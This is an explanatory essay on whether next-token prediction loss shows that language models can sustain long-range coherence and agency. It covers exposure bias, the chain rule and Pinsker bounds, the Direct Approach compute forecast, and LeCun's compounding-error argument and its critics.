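# Whether next-token prediction loss measures long-range coherence and agency

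## How prediction loss is measured and what a long task requires

A language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece. Developers train and compare these models largely by one number, the cross-entropy loss, which is low when a model gave high probability to what came next. The loss falls smoothly and predictably as models and their training data grow. Researchers call these regularities scaling laws, and *AI and humanity's long conversation* (2026) credits them with much of the investment in AI and data centres over the past five years.

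Much of the work people want from AI, such as writing a book, finding a fault in a large program or running a research project, takes a skilled person hours or weeks, over thousands of steps that depend on one another. Prediction loss scores a model's predictions one token at a time, on text that somebody else has already finished. Researchers disagree about whether a low loss shows that a model can complete such long tasks, and some forecasts of advanced AI depend on the answer. In *Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, Barnett and Besiroglu (2023) used loss to estimate how much computation a transformative system would need, and Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, built an interactive timelines model on their method.

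### Tokens, loss and perplexity

A language model predicts tokens, which are words or parts of words. In English, most tokens are close to whole words, but in other languages they tend to be smaller. In the textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) count 27 tokens in the twelve-word German title of one of Einstein's papers. Loss per token is therefore comparable only between models that split text into tokens in the same way.

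Given the words "So long and thanks for", a model might put probability 0.44 on "all", 0.33 on "the" and the rest on other tokens. If the text goes on with "all", the loss at that position is minus the logarithm of 0.44, or 0.82. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. The loss on a whole text is the average over its T tokens:

$$L = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ln q(w_t \mid w_1,\dots,w_{t-1})$$

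where q is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Take a text of four tokens:

| Probability given to the actual token | Loss in nats |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.11 |
| 0.5 | 0.69 |
| 0.8 | 0.22 |
| 0.1 | 2.30 |
| Mean | 0.83 |

Perplexity, the exponential of the loss, is 2.3 here, so the model was roughly as uncertain as if it had been choosing among 2.3 equally likely tokens each time. The one bad prediction accounts for more than two thirds of the total loss. The average would be the same wherever in the text that prediction fell, and whether the token was an unimportant adjective or the minus sign in a calculation.

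The four probabilities multiply to 0.036, the probability the model gave to the whole passage. The negative natural logarithm of 0.036 is 3.32, which is also the sum of the four losses. The summed loss therefore scores the full text. The difficulties come from averaging the losses and from measuring them on text the model didn't write.

### Entropy and excess loss

No model can bring its loss on ordinary text down to zero, because writers could have gone on in many ways. Arora and Goyal (2023), in *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models*, write the expected loss as a sum of two parts:

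$$\text{expected loss} = H(p) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q)$$

H(p) is the entropy, or how unpredictable the text itself is, where p is the set of probabilities with which people write each next token. The other term is the excess loss, or KL divergence, which is zero only if the model's probabilities match the human ones exactly. Henighan, Kaplan and Katz (2020) call it the reducible loss in *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling*.

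Arora and Goyal illustrate excess loss with an old puzzle sentence: "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence." Any reader asked who feared violence will name the councilmen, so the entropy of the answer is zero. A model that assigns equal probability to the councilmen and the demonstrators has a loss of ln 2, about 0.69 nats, all of which is excess.

On real text the entropy is much the larger part. The scaling law for Chinchilla, a family of models from 2022, puts the loss at

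$$L = 1.61 + \frac{406.4}{N^{0.34}} + \frac{410.7}{D^{0.28}}$$

for N parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and D tokens of training data. With 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens this comes to 1.86 nats, of which 0.25 is excess. Make both quantities ten times larger and the loss drops to 1.73, a fall of 7 percent, while the excess halves. That is why Arora and Goyal think it a mistake to infer from a tiny change in loss that little has changed in what a model can do.

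Nobody can directly observe how much of a model's loss is entropy and how much is excess. The entropy figure of 1.61 is an estimate, made by fitting a curve and extending it to infinite size. A model's loss on real text gives an upper bound on the entropy, and *Large language models and the entropy of English* (2025) uses models in that way, but the bound doesn't show how far below it the true value lies. Arora and Goyal point out that measuring the excess at a given word would require human readers. The uncertainty matters more as models improve. If the true entropy were 1.55, the excess of the model above would be 0.31 rather than 0.25, a modest correction, but the excess of a model with a loss of 1.64 would be 0.09 rather than 0.03, three times as large.

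### Teacher forcing, rollouts and exposure bias

Claude Shannon had people guess a text letter by letter and told them the right letter whenever they guessed wrong. Developers train language models in much the same way. After each prediction, they add the true token to the context, whatever the model predicted, and have the model predict the next one. Jurafsky and Martin call this by its usual name, teacher forcing. Developers also measure loss on held-out text this way, so the model always continues from a context that a person wrote.

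The name "teacher forcing" goes back to Williams and Zipser (1989), in *A Learning Algorithm for Continually Running Fully Recurrent Neural Networks*. In recurrent networks, outputs feed back in as inputs, and they used the term for replacing the network's actual output with the correct one before the next step. Machine Learning Mastery's *What is Teacher Forcing for Recurrent Neural Networks?* quotes a sentence in which they describe the technique as already in frequent use.

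When a model is in use, it produces a token, adds it to the context, and predicts again from the longer context. *Why Exposure Bias Matters* (Arora, El Asri and colleagues, 2022) calls the resulting sequence a rollout, a term from imitation learning, the study of how machines learn to act by copying an expert. In these terms, the context is the state, the next token is the action, and teacher forcing is a case of behaviour cloning, which means learning to act by predicting the expert's next action from recordings. *Scheduled Sampling for Sequence Prediction with Recurrent Neural Networks* (Bengio, Vinyals and colleagues, 2015) had already warned that an early mistake goes back into the model as input, and that the model may then be in a state it never encountered during training. A few months later, *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks* (Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues,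 2015) called this mismatch exposure bias, because training exposes the model only to human data and never to its own predictions.

For any context c, let d(c) be the KL divergence between what people would write next and what the model predicts. The excess loss is the average of d(c) over contexts that people wrote, but in a rollout the relevant average is over contexts that the model wrote. A low excess loss doesn't by itself limit the rollout average, because the model may produce contexts that rarely occur in human text.

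Loss is hard to measure on a model's own rollouts because no reference text gives the correct next word once the model's wording differs from it. Ranzato and colleagues give the example of a reference that reads "I took a long walk" and a model that has so far written "I took a walk". The fifth word of the reference is "walk", so scoring the model against it would reward "I took a walk walk". To estimate the error on rollouts, Arora and colleagues had to use a second language model in place of the human writer, so the estimate is only as good as that second model.

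Bengio and colleagues also reported an early case in which loss improved while output quality got worse. Dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training, raised the probability their image-captioning model gave to human captions. But the captions it generated scored slightly lower on BLEU, a measure of word overlap with human captions, at 28.1 with dropout and 28.8 without. The gap is small and a caption is only about ten words long, so the result shows that loss and output quality can diverge but gives little evidence of how far.

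In *Generalization in Generation*, Schmidt (2019) complained that people use "teacher forcing" and "exposure bias" interchangeably, though teacher forcing is at most the cause of exposure bias. Schmidt argued that teacher forcing follows directly from the rule that the probability of a sequence is the product of the probabilities of its steps, and that a model with enough capacity could match its training distribution under this procedure. On that account, exposure bias is a failure to generalize. I would say that the mismatch between training and generation exists for every model trained this way, but that we need experiments to measure how much damage it does.

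### Four abilities that long work requires

"Long-range coherence and agency" covers several abilities, and a model can have one without the others. The simplest is staying consistent over a long output. A test would have a model write a novel or a long technical manual and then count contradictions, such as a character whose age changes or a variable whose meaning changes between chapters. Arora and colleagues ran a short version, giving a model the first 50 tokens of Wikipedia passages, letting it continue up to 512, and checking the result for repetition, among other things. The teacher-forced loss doesn't test consistency directly because the model predicts each token from human-written context that is already consistent. It also gives very little weight to the tokens that depend on distant context. If 20 tokens in a 100,000-token novel depend on a fact from the opening chapter, a model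 that has lost the fact and splits its probability evenly between two possibilities each time adds about 0.00014 nats to its average loss.

Planning means choosing a step now because of what it makes possible several steps later. Mazes, proofs and rhymed verse all require it, and a tester can check whether the finished path, proof or couplet works. Under teacher forcing, the context supplies the correct early steps, which may make the later ones easy to predict. If a correct answer has 100 tokens, and a model gives probability 0.1 to the crucial first token and 0.999 to each of the rest, its mean loss is only 0.024 nats per token, but it will write out the correct answer about 9 percent of the time. The problem shows in the total loss on that answer, 2.4 nats, but not in an average over a large body of text.

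Teacher forcing doesn't test whether a model recovers from its own errors, because the true token replaces any wrong one before the model continues. One could test recovery by changing a digit halfway through the model's working on a calculation and checking whether the final answer is still right, or by following the model through a long task and counting the mistakes it makes and later repairs. Human text includes people correcting their own mistakes, so models get some practice at the form of a correction, but the mistakes models make may be of a different kind.

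The remaining ability is acting in an environment that responds to the model's actions. When a model only writes, the next context is the old one plus a token. When it runs a command on a computer, the next context also contains the computer's output, which depends on the command. A suitable test gives the model a faulty program, a terminal and no human help, and checks at the end whether the program works. Training text can include recorded sessions of programmers at work, but the loss on them measures how well the model predicts what the programmer typed. Predicting an equally good command that the programmer didn't choose doesn't lower the loss, and failed sessions count as much as successful ones.

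### Pretraining and post-training

Almost everything above concerns pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next token across enormous collections of text. The result is a base model, and the losses in scaling laws are those of base models. The assistants and agents that people use have gone through further training, called post-training. Jurafsky and Martin's January 2026 draft listed two stages of post-training, instruction tuning and preference alignment, and their August draft adds reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. In instruction tuning, the model still learns by predicting tokens, but the text consists of instructions and good responses to them. Preference alignment trains the model to produce the response that a judge chose over one that the judge rejected. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model works through multi-step problems with a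 clear right answer, and training favours the attempts that reach it.

This complicates any comparison between loss and performance on long tasks, because loss is usually measured on the base model, while performance is measured on a system that has since had a good deal of other training.

Researchers hold roughly three views on what the loss shows. Some think a low enough loss guarantees long-range competence, because if nobody can tell a model's long outputs from an expert's, the model must be about as capable as the expert. Others think loss doesn't measure long-range competence, because small errors at each step can compound once a model continues from its own output. A third group thinks loss measures an underlying ability that post-training then turns into agency.

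## The view that a low enough loss guarantees long-range competence

A proof supports the first view. Excess losses add up across a text, so if a model's excess per token is small enough, its complete texts can't differ much from people's, even when it writes them without help. The disagreement is mostly over how small the excess has to be and whether the text contains the skills that people want from AI.

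### From single tokens to whole texts

Let P(x) be the probability that people write a particular text x of H tokens, and Q(x) the probability that the model generates it. Both are products of next-token probabilities, so the logarithm of their ratio is a sum:

$$\ln\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}=\sum_{t=1}^{H}\ln\frac{p(x_t\mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})}{q(x_t\mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})}$$

Now average both sides over texts that people write. The left side becomes the KL divergence between whole texts, and each term on the right becomes the excess loss at one position under teacher forcing. If the excess averages e nats per token, then

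$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q)=He$$

This is the chain rule for KL divergence, which holds exactly, however strongly the tokens depend on one another. Cao and Vempala (2025) prove in *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* that the length of a text times the loss equals the entropy of the whole text plus this divergence, which is the same result in another form.

Pinsker's inequality, a standard result in information theory, converts the divergence into a limit on behaviour. For any event A,

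$$|P(A)-Q(A)|\le\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q)}=\sqrt{\frac{He}{2}}$$

An event here is any property one could check from the finished text, such as a program compiling or a novel never contradicting itself. Q(A) is the probability that the model's rollout has the property. If 90 percent of the programs in the data work and the right-hand side is 0.1, then at least 80 percent of the model's programs work. This holds even though nobody measured the loss on anything the model wrote.

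This partly addresses the worry about exposure bias. A model with low excess loss can still make terrible predictions in contexts that people rarely write, but the low loss limits how often its rollouts reach those contexts. If people almost never produce a certain kind of context, the model produces it with probability at most about √(He/2).

The bound is informative over long texts only if the excess loss is tiny. With an excess of 0.01 nats per token, the bound reaches 1 at 200 tokens and is uninformative beyond that length. Keeping the gap to 0.1 over 10,000 tokens, roughly 7,500 words of English, requires an excess of about 0.000002 nats per token. Chinchilla's estimated excess was 0.25 nats per token, at which the bound reaches 1 after eight tokens.

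For some models, the bound is nearly exact. Suppose a model matches human writing except that, at each token, it has a one in a thousand chance of writing something no person would write. Its excess loss is 0.001 nats per token. The probability that it makes at least one such slip within 1,000 tokens is 63 percent, close to the bound of 71 percent. Another model with the same excess loss might only use certain synonyms slightly too often, and its programs and proofs would be as good as anyone's. The average loss doesn't distinguish between the two models. In the view that per-step errors compound, something like the first model is the normal case.

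### Pushing the loss to its minimum

The argument from Pinsker's inequality assumes a low loss. Cao and Vempala ask what follows if a developer only minimizes the loss for a model of a given size. They consider a test that takes some human text and a k-token continuation, and outputs yes or no. For example, it might check whether every step of a calculation is right. The test's advantage is the difference between how often it outputs yes for the model's continuations and for human ones.

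Whenever a test has advantage α over k tokens, there provably exists a somewhat larger model whose loss is lower by at least α²/(4k) nats per token. The larger model multiplies the original probability of each continuation the test flags by e^(−α), then rescales the probabilities to sum to one. For a test with an advantage of 0.1 over 1,000 tokens, the guaranteed reduction is 0.0000025 nats per token.

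Loss can't fall forever, so such gains must eventually run out. Once a modest increase in the model's size no longer lowers the loss by that much, no test up to a given size has that advantage. The developer doesn't need to know what the tests are, because minimising the loss removes every sort of incoherence that a small enough program could detect within k tokens. The required size of the model grows only polynomially with k and doesn't depend on the length of the document.

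This result is much better than one might have expected, but its conditions are demanding. The theorem concerns recurrent networks, whereas the models above are transformers. It assumes that training finds the lowest loss possible at each size, which ordinary training may not do, and Cao and Vempala do not settle how much data would be needed. The guarantee also covers at most k tokens of the model's own writing at a stretch, because the continuations start from human-written text.

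The larger problem is running time. The improved model in the proof has to go through every possible continuation of k tokens, which means 10²⁰ continuations for an alphabet of only 100 tokens and a window of ten. Cao and Vempala think that exponential running time is unavoidable for some kinds of text, such as a number followed by its prime factors. A small program can check the factors by multiplying them, but researchers believe that no efficient method finds the factors of very large numbers. A model of practical size would fail to predict the factors, no matter how long it was trained. Its loss on such text would also stay high, so the example doesn't contradict the chain rule, but it does show that a low enough loss may be out of reach.

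### The last bits of loss

*The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020), an essay that the writer Gwern published after OpenAI announced GPT-3, explains why differences in loss of a few millionths of a nat might matter more than anything else, even though they look negligible.

Gwern describes how a model's loss falls during training, measured in bits per character (one bit is 0.69 nats). An untrained model has a loss of 8 bits. Learning which letters are common lowers it to about 5, and learning which words exist lowers it to 3 or 4. Learning associations between words brings it below 3, and at around 2 the model's sentences begin to make sense. After that, each improvement is smaller and requires learning something harder.

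The essay's example is a sentence in which Janelle eats some ice cream "because she likes sweet things". A model that doesn't connect names with pronouns has to guess between "he" and "she", which adds one bit to its total loss on the sentence. The sentence is about 70 characters long, so failing to make the connection raises the average loss by less than 0.02 bits per character. Errors over longer distances add even less. For a story that describes a character as alive and, ten sentences later, as dead, Gwern estimates that the underlying fault adds less than 0.0001 bits per character.

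Gwern estimates that people who play the same guessing game reach about 0.7 bits. Models of the time were more than 0.4 bits worse. Gwern argues that this gap must consist of everything the models still got wrong, such as cause and effect, common sense, the motives of a dozen people scheming at a dinner, and the choice of words that build towards an essay's conclusion. He writes that "the last bits are deepest" and compares them to decisions in a person's life. Almost everybody handles almost every decision equally well, but one bad choice among millions can put someone in prison, so a tiny improvement in the average may matter a great deal.

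This view is right in the limit, where a model with no excess loss confuses who is alive and who is dead exactly as often as human authors do. The argument is weaker for a model with some excess loss. Deep understanding lowers the loss slightly, but a slight fall in loss need not come from deep understanding. A model could lower its loss by the same hundredth of a bit by memorising more surnames or website layouts.

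Gwern also raised this objection. A model might keep learning surface detail without ever learning the reasoning, or the reasoning might affect the text so little that learning it would take more text than exists. Gwern considered the thesis logically impeccable but had never found it convincing. GPT-3 changed Gwern's mind because it had learned to pick up new tasks from a few examples, though nobody had trained it to do so. That is evidence about how training happened to go, which information theory alone couldn't have provided.

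The comparison with human guessers is also of limited use. Researchers had reported by 2022, in a paper that Cao and Vempala cite, that language models beat people at next-token prediction. But people are bad at assigning probabilities to the next word of someone else's text, even text they could easily have written themselves. The guarantee depends on the excess loss, which measures how far the model is from the way people write, not on whether the model outscores people at guessing.

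### The Direct Approach

Barnett and Besiroglu used the idea to make a forecast. In their method, which Epoch AI calls the Direct Approach, they predict loss from computing power, use that loss to estimate how much text a judge would need to recognise the model, and infer competence from that amount.

The method starts from the Chinchilla scaling law. Training a model with N parameters on D tokens takes about 6ND floating-point operations. For each computing budget, Barnett and Besiroglu choose the N and D that give the lowest loss. With the original constants, the excess loss then falls roughly as the budget to the power −0.15, so cutting it to a tenth takes about three million times as much computing. Henighan and colleagues had found similarly smooth trends for images, video and mathematics, which gave some reason to think the method could work for any task a model learns by prediction.

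Next comes an ideal judge, who knows the exact probabilities that people and the model assign to every text. The judge begins at even odds, reads one token at a time, and updates by Bayes' rule. This is a sequential test of the kind that the statistician Abraham Wald described in 1945. Suppose the judge stops at 90 percent confidence either way. The odds are then nine to one, and their logarithm is ln 9, or 2.20. The judge is right nine times in ten, so the evidence in favour of the truth averages 0.9 × 2.20 − 0.1 × 2.20 = 1.76 nats by the time the test ends. Each token contributes e nats on average, which gives

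$$\text{tokens needed}\approx\frac{1.76}{e}$$

At an excess of 0.01, the ideal judge needs about 176 tokens.

Human judges do worse than an ideal judge. Barnett and Besiroglu assume that each token shifts a person's log odds by only a fraction of the ideal amount, and they call the ratio of the ideal shift to the actual one the slowdown. For example, a judge who notices only 2 percent of the evidence has a slowdown of 50. A model's k-performance is the number of tokens a human expert needs to reliably tell the model from a person.

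| Excess loss per token (nats) | Ideal judge | Slowdown of 10 | Slowdown of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 7 tokens | 70 | 350 |
| 0.01 | 176 | 1,760 | 8,800 |
| 0.001 | 1,760 | 17,600 | 88,000 |

Barnett and Besiroglu then assume that "indistinguishability implies competence," an idea they trace to Turing's imitation game. They illustrate it with chess. If a grandmaster acting as judge needs 250 moves to tell a program from another grandmaster, and nearly all games end sooner, the program must play about as well as a grandmaster, because the judge could use any weakness to identify it. Likewise, if an expert can't tell a model's research papers from human ones within the length of a paper, the model can do whatever writing such papers requires.

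Epoch AI estimates that a typical scientific paper has about 5,600 tokens, and the median guess for the slowdown in an internal poll was 53. For a model to last 5,600 tokens against a judge with that slowdown, its excess loss must fall to about 0.017 nats. Under the original Chinchilla constants, this requires roughly 2 × 10³¹ FLOP, about 35 million times what Chinchilla used. If the slowdown is 10, the compute required rises to about 10³⁶ FLOP.

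Barnett and Besiroglu put the slowdown between about 10 and 289 and the necessary k-performance between about 3,000 and 142,000 tokens, each with 70 percent probability. Their resulting distribution for the required computing spans dozens of orders of magnitude. Epoch AI's timelines model combined a version of this estimate with projections of spending, hardware and better algorithms. In the published results, its median date for transformative AI, meaning AI with effects comparable to the industrial revolution, was 2029.

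Convergence Analysis' *Now THIS is forecasting* (2024) tried other settings, starting from a median of 2033. The median moved to 2057 when the group required the model to fool the judge for ten times as long, and to 2076 when it assumed judges only two to five times slower than the ideal.

### How much depends on the judge

Better judges push the date back because the model needs more training to fool them. Fooling a worse judge takes less training, but it is also weaker evidence of competence.

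In the example above, an excess of 0.017 nats per token over 5,600 tokens adds up to 93 nats. An ideal judge who read one whole paper would typically end with odds of about 10⁴⁰ to one on the right answer. Pinsker's inequality gives no useful bound at that size, so every one of the model's papers could contain a fatal mistake. The inference holds only if human judges catch the errors that matter and miss only harmless evidence, such as comma use and word frequencies. That might be true of experts with plenty of time, but readers often overlook subtle flaws in proofs, and those flaws matter. The slowdown lowers the computing estimates from about 10⁴² FLOP, for an ideal judge and a paper-length text, to something that might happen this century, but the lower estimates rest on a guess about what readers notice instead of a theorem.

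The forecaster Nuño Sempere disliked the slowdown for a different reason. In *Review of Epoch's Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, Sempere points out that judges who knew they were updating too slowly could correct for it. Sempere guesses that people also update in the wrong direction, taking evidence for one side as evidence for the other.

The review also questions the assumption that the judge's confidence is almost exactly at the threshold when the test ends. This assumption fails if the model is nearly perfect but makes rare, obvious errors, like the malformed hands in some AI-generated pictures. The model with one impossible token in a thousand is an example. At an excess of 0.001 nats and a slowdown of 50, the formula gives 88,000 tokens, but a person would identify the model at the first impossible token, after about 1,000 tokens.

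For text written by the model, Barnett and Besiroglu's formula uses the KL divergence D(Q‖P), where Q is the model's distribution and P is the human one, whereas the excess loss is D(P‖Q). The two are nearly equal if the model's probabilities are close to the human ones at every token. But if the model sometimes writes what no person would, D(Q‖P) is infinite even when the excess loss is small. Scaling laws for loss therefore don't directly predict how long a model's own text would escape detection.

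Barnett and Besiroglu proposed an experiment to measure the slowdown. Volunteers would uncover a text word by word and stop when they were 90 percent sure whether a person or a model had written it, with rewards for speed and for accurate confidence. The results would also show whether a single constant slowdown describes people. They also suggested applying the method to noughts and crosses, chess and Go, and comparing its estimates with the computing those games actually took. In 2023 they said the approach had not yet been tested empirically, and Epoch AI called the slowdown perhaps the most subjective parameter in its timelines model.

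### An upper bound on difficulty

A system can be competent without being indistinguishable from a human expert, even if indistinguishability does imply competence. Barnett and Besiroglu acknowledge this, giving the example of a program that plays Go extremely well but nothing like a person. They present their computing figures as an upper bound because copying human experts closely enough would be one way to automate their work, and other ways may need far less computing.

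It is hard to say how much less compute is actually needed. Epoch AI doubted that the bound is more than a few orders of magnitude above the true requirement, provided that models of this general type remain the main approach. To adjust for the gap, it multiplied each estimate's distance from 10²⁵ FLOP, measured in orders of magnitude, by five sevenths, so a requirement of 10³⁹ FLOP becomes 10³⁵. The fraction is a judgement call, and it affects a forecast as much as many of the measured inputs do.

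There is good reason to think that predicting a text is often harder than doing the work that produced it. In the earlier example of the text with prime factors, the author can pick some primes and multiply them, which is easy, but a model that reads from left to right sees the product first and has to factor it. Much expert writing is similar. A paper states a theorem and then gives a clean proof, leaving out months of failed attempts. To predict the first line of the proof, the model has to find in one step what the author found by trial and error. So predicting a researcher's published text can be harder than doing the research, and a model with a notebook and time to try things out might be able to do the research even if its loss is far above the threshold.

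Sempere concluded that the result is a conditional forecast of an upper bound, called the approach elegant, and recommended publishing it. That seems a fair description, and it limits what we can conclude from later events. Epoch AI (2026) reported in November that none of six models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, met its standard for an employee when tested on tasks from its own staff's work. This doesn't refute the claim that a low enough loss guarantees competence, because nobody has shown that the models' loss was anywhere near the required level, and a success wouldn't have confirmed it, since developers train such systems with much more than prediction.

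Forecasters can also predict performance without using loss. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, fitted benchmark accuracy directly to the training budget. With the ratio of tokens to parameters held fixed, a simple power law described the logarithm of accuracy on several popular benchmarks. Forecasters using this method don't have to say what a given loss means, but they can predict only abilities they can already measure in smaller models. The Direct Approach was appealing because it might also apply to abilities no model yet had.

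### The unknown entropy of text

The Direct Approach takes the excess loss from the Chinchilla law, whose entropy term is an estimate fitted along with four other constants. Sempere alluded to the risk that a formula with this many free parameters can fit almost any data.

In 2024 Epoch AI's researchers tried to reproduce the fit, using data read off a graph in the Chinchilla paper, and concluded that the published formula didn't match the data. Convergence Analysis lists both sets of constants. The original fit has an entropy of 1.69 nats (Arora and Goyal print it as 1.61, which leaves the excess unchanged), and the new one has 1.82, or 1.89 if it includes a few outlying data points. For Chinchilla, the original constants and the new ones without outliers give almost the same total loss, 1.94 and 1.96 nats, but the excess over entropy is 0.25 and 0.14 nats respectively. The forecast changed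 much more than the total loss did. When Convergence Analysis put the new constants into a notebook version of the forecast, the median computing requirement fell a hundredfold, from about 10³⁶ to 10³⁴ FLOP, and the median date moved from 2054 to 2044.

More careful fitting might not settle the matter, because the constant may not be the entropy of text. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues study training with limited data and unlimited computing. They use the level at which a fitted curve flattens out to estimate the best loss that one training recipe can reach on that data. They find that this limit is lower for better-tuned recipes, so it depends partly on the recipe.

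Language may not have a fixed entropy. The Direct Approach models language as a stationary, ergodic process, which means roughly that its statistics don't change over time and that one long enough sample reveals them all. Barnett and Besiroglu acknowledge that real language isn't like this, but defend the assumption as a useful approximation. In *Large language models and the entropy of English*, four models' predictions of web text kept improving as the context grew to about 10,000 characters, with no sign of levelling off, though for poetry the improvement did seem to level off. The results for three of the four models agreed almost perfectly beyond 1,000 characters, which makes it less likely that the trend is specific to one model.

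If more context keeps making text more predictable, a constant fitted to models with short contexts includes some learnable structure that is treated as noise, so the excess loss looks smaller than it is. The missing part is the long-range dependencies, which a guarantee of long-range coherence would most need to include.

### Skills and situations missing from the text

The guarantee compares a model with the writers of its data. Zero excess loss on web text would mean matching the web, where expert work is a small share. Since the excess can't be negative on any category of text, the excess on one category can be as high as the average divided by that category's share of the tokens, but no higher. If research papers supply a thousandth of the tokens, an average excess of 0.01 nats is compatible with an excess of up to 10 nats per token on the papers. A real model would surely do better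 than that, but the average isn't enough to establish it. Measuring loss on the papers alone would solve this particular problem. Barnett and Besiroglu wanted scaling laws for economically valuable tasks, but the one they had came from internet text.

Sempere also wondered whether papers containing new discoveries fit the assumption of ergodicity, and whether that assumption is about texts that exist, texts that people will write, or texts that they could write. A model can learn only from texts that already exist.

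A model could match scientific papers perfectly without doing the research they describe, because the events in Pinsker's inequality are properties of the text alone. Suppose that a paper describes an experiment and then reports that a drug lowered blood pressure by 8 percent. The author measured that result in a laboratory. A model without a laboratory can at best spread its probability over the results that are plausible given the earlier text, and zero excess loss may require exactly that, since the earlier text doesn't settle the result. The model would then write competent papers that no reader could tell from real ones, but the measurements in them would be invented.

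In principle, the chain rule extends to an agent acting in an environment. A computer responds to a command in the same way whoever typed it, so its responses add nothing to the divergence, and only the agent's own tokens count. If an agent had a tiny excess loss on experts' actions, as recorded in some environment, it would succeed nearly as often as the experts in that environment. But most training text is nothing like such a recording. An agent may start with unfamiliar tools, a private codebase and instructions that no one has written before, a combination that makes up practically none of the data. The average loss then puts no useful limit on the agent's errors, because Pinsker's inequality only limits how often a model's own choices take it away from human-like text, and here the task puts it outside that text from the first step.

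## The view that per-step errors compound over long outputs

A model may go wrong even on familiar ground, simply because its output is long. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks who was then chief AI scientist at Meta, made this argument in a 2024 podcast interview, and *Highlights from Lex Fridman’s interview of Yann LeCun* reproduces it in his own words. Each token a model produces has some probability of taking the answer outside the set of reasonable answers. If that probability is e at every token, and the errors are independent, an answer of n tokens is still correct at the end with probability

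$$(1-e)^n$$

which falls exponentially as the answer gets longer. Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, works out how fast. At an error rate of 1 percent, half of all answers have gone wrong after about 70 tokens, and at 0.1 percent after about 700. Even at the lower rate, only one 10,000-token answer in about 22,000 would be correct throughout.

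LeCun wanted a different kind of system rather than more effort to lower e. Such a system would search for a good answer in an abstract form before putting it into words.

The formula rests on two assumptions. Errors are independent and equally likely at every token, and a model never recovers from one.

### Errors that depend on one another

LeCun himself called independence "a very strong assumption". Strictly speaking, the argument doesn't need it. Let h_t be the probability that token t goes wrong, given that everything before it is right. Then, however the errors depend on one another,

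$$P(\text{all } n \text{ tokens correct})=\prod_{t=1}^{n}(1-h_t)$$

This falls exponentially as long as h_t stays above some fixed level, but there are reasons to think that it often won't.

Errors tend to come in groups. Suppose a model makes one error per 1,000 tokens on average. If the errors are independent, 37 percent of its 1,000-token answers contain no errors. If they come ten at a time, because a single misreading of the question causes all ten, about 90 percent contain none.

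The risk of an error can also fall as an answer goes on. In a proof, choosing the method may be hard and the rest routine. If the risk at token t were 0.1/t², about 84 percent of answers would stay correct no matter how long they ran.

This reply is weaker for long projects, because they keep requiring new decisions. A program with a hundred functions has at least a hundred places where the design can go wrong. If the risk is the same at each, the chance of getting them all right still falls exponentially, but with the number of decisions rather than the number of tokens. The risk could even rise as the work goes on, since a novelist has more to stay consistent with in chapter thirty than in chapter two.

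### Errors that a model can repair

Whether a model can recover from an error depends on what counts as leaving the set of correct answers. Under a strict definition, an answer leaves the set only when no continuation could make it right, so recovery is impossible. Such errors are rare in writing, because a model that has written a wrong sum can still point out the mistake and correct it. If any false statement counts as leaving the set, errors are more common, but the model can repair many of them. The formula gives the lowest probability of a correct answer when it combines the higher error rate of this looser definition with the strict definition's assumption that errors are permanent.

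Miranda proposes a model with two states, on track and off track. At each step, a system that is on track leaves with probability e, and one that is off track returns with probability r. Over a long output, the share of time on track settles at

$$\frac{r}{r+e}$$

With e at 1 percent and r at 10 percent, this is 91 percent for an output of any length. With the same e, LeCun's formula gives 0.004 percent after 1,000 tokens. According to Miranda, recovery could come from a verifier, such as the Lean proof checker, which lets a system go back and retry a rejected step. Miranda accepts the algebra of the exponential formula but thinks experiments should decide between the two curves.

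Recovery helps less when the model acts in the world, because some mistakes, such as deleting the only copy of a file, can't be undone the way a sentence can be retracted. For a task with such steps, the strict reading is correct, with e as the probability of an irreversible mistake.

Real models seem to break both assumptions. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) found that when models answer directly, their step accuracy falls over the course of a task, which is worse than the formula assumes. But it also found that earlier mistakes don't affect models that reason before answering.

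### From step accuracy to task length

The same algebra gives a more hopeful result when one solves it for length. Sinha and colleagues keep both assumptions for the sake of illustration and ask how long a task can be if a model is to finish it with probability s. If each step succeeds with probability p, a task of H steps succeeds with probability p^H, and setting this equal to s gives

$$H_s=\frac{\ln s}{\ln p}$$

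| Step accuracy | Steps at 50% success | Steps at 80% success | Steps at 99% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 69 | 22 | 1 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 223 | 10 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 2,231 | 100 |

Raising step accuracy from 99 to 99.9 percent adds less than one point on a test of single steps, but it makes the feasible task ten times longer. Halving the error rate roughly doubles the length. The length of task a model can finish may therefore grow exponentially while gains in step accuracy shrink, which is the "illusion" of the paper's title. The feasible length also depends heavily on the required reliability. In the table, a model that finishes 693 steps half the time can complete only ten if it has to succeed 99 times in 100.

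The excess loss from a scaling law is a poor substitute for the per-step error rate in this formula. If the two were proportional, a tenfold longer task would need a tenfold smaller excess loss, which under the Chinchilla law takes about three million times as much computing. Sinha and colleagues cite a measurement by METR, a group that evaluates AI models, which found that the length of software task the best models complete half the time doubled every seven months. That is a tenfold increase in about two years, and no developer increased its computing by close to three million times in that period. Either errors on tasks fall much faster than the excess loss does, or most of the improvement came from something other than lower pretraining loss.

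### The driver who leaves the road

LeCun's formula assumes that an early error doesn't make later ones more likely, so errors don't really compound. The chance of a perfect result falls only because a longer output has more opportunities for error. Robotics researchers had already studied the worse case, in which one error leads to others. Ross and Bagnell (2010) showed in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* that the total error in behaviour cloning can grow with the square of the task's length.

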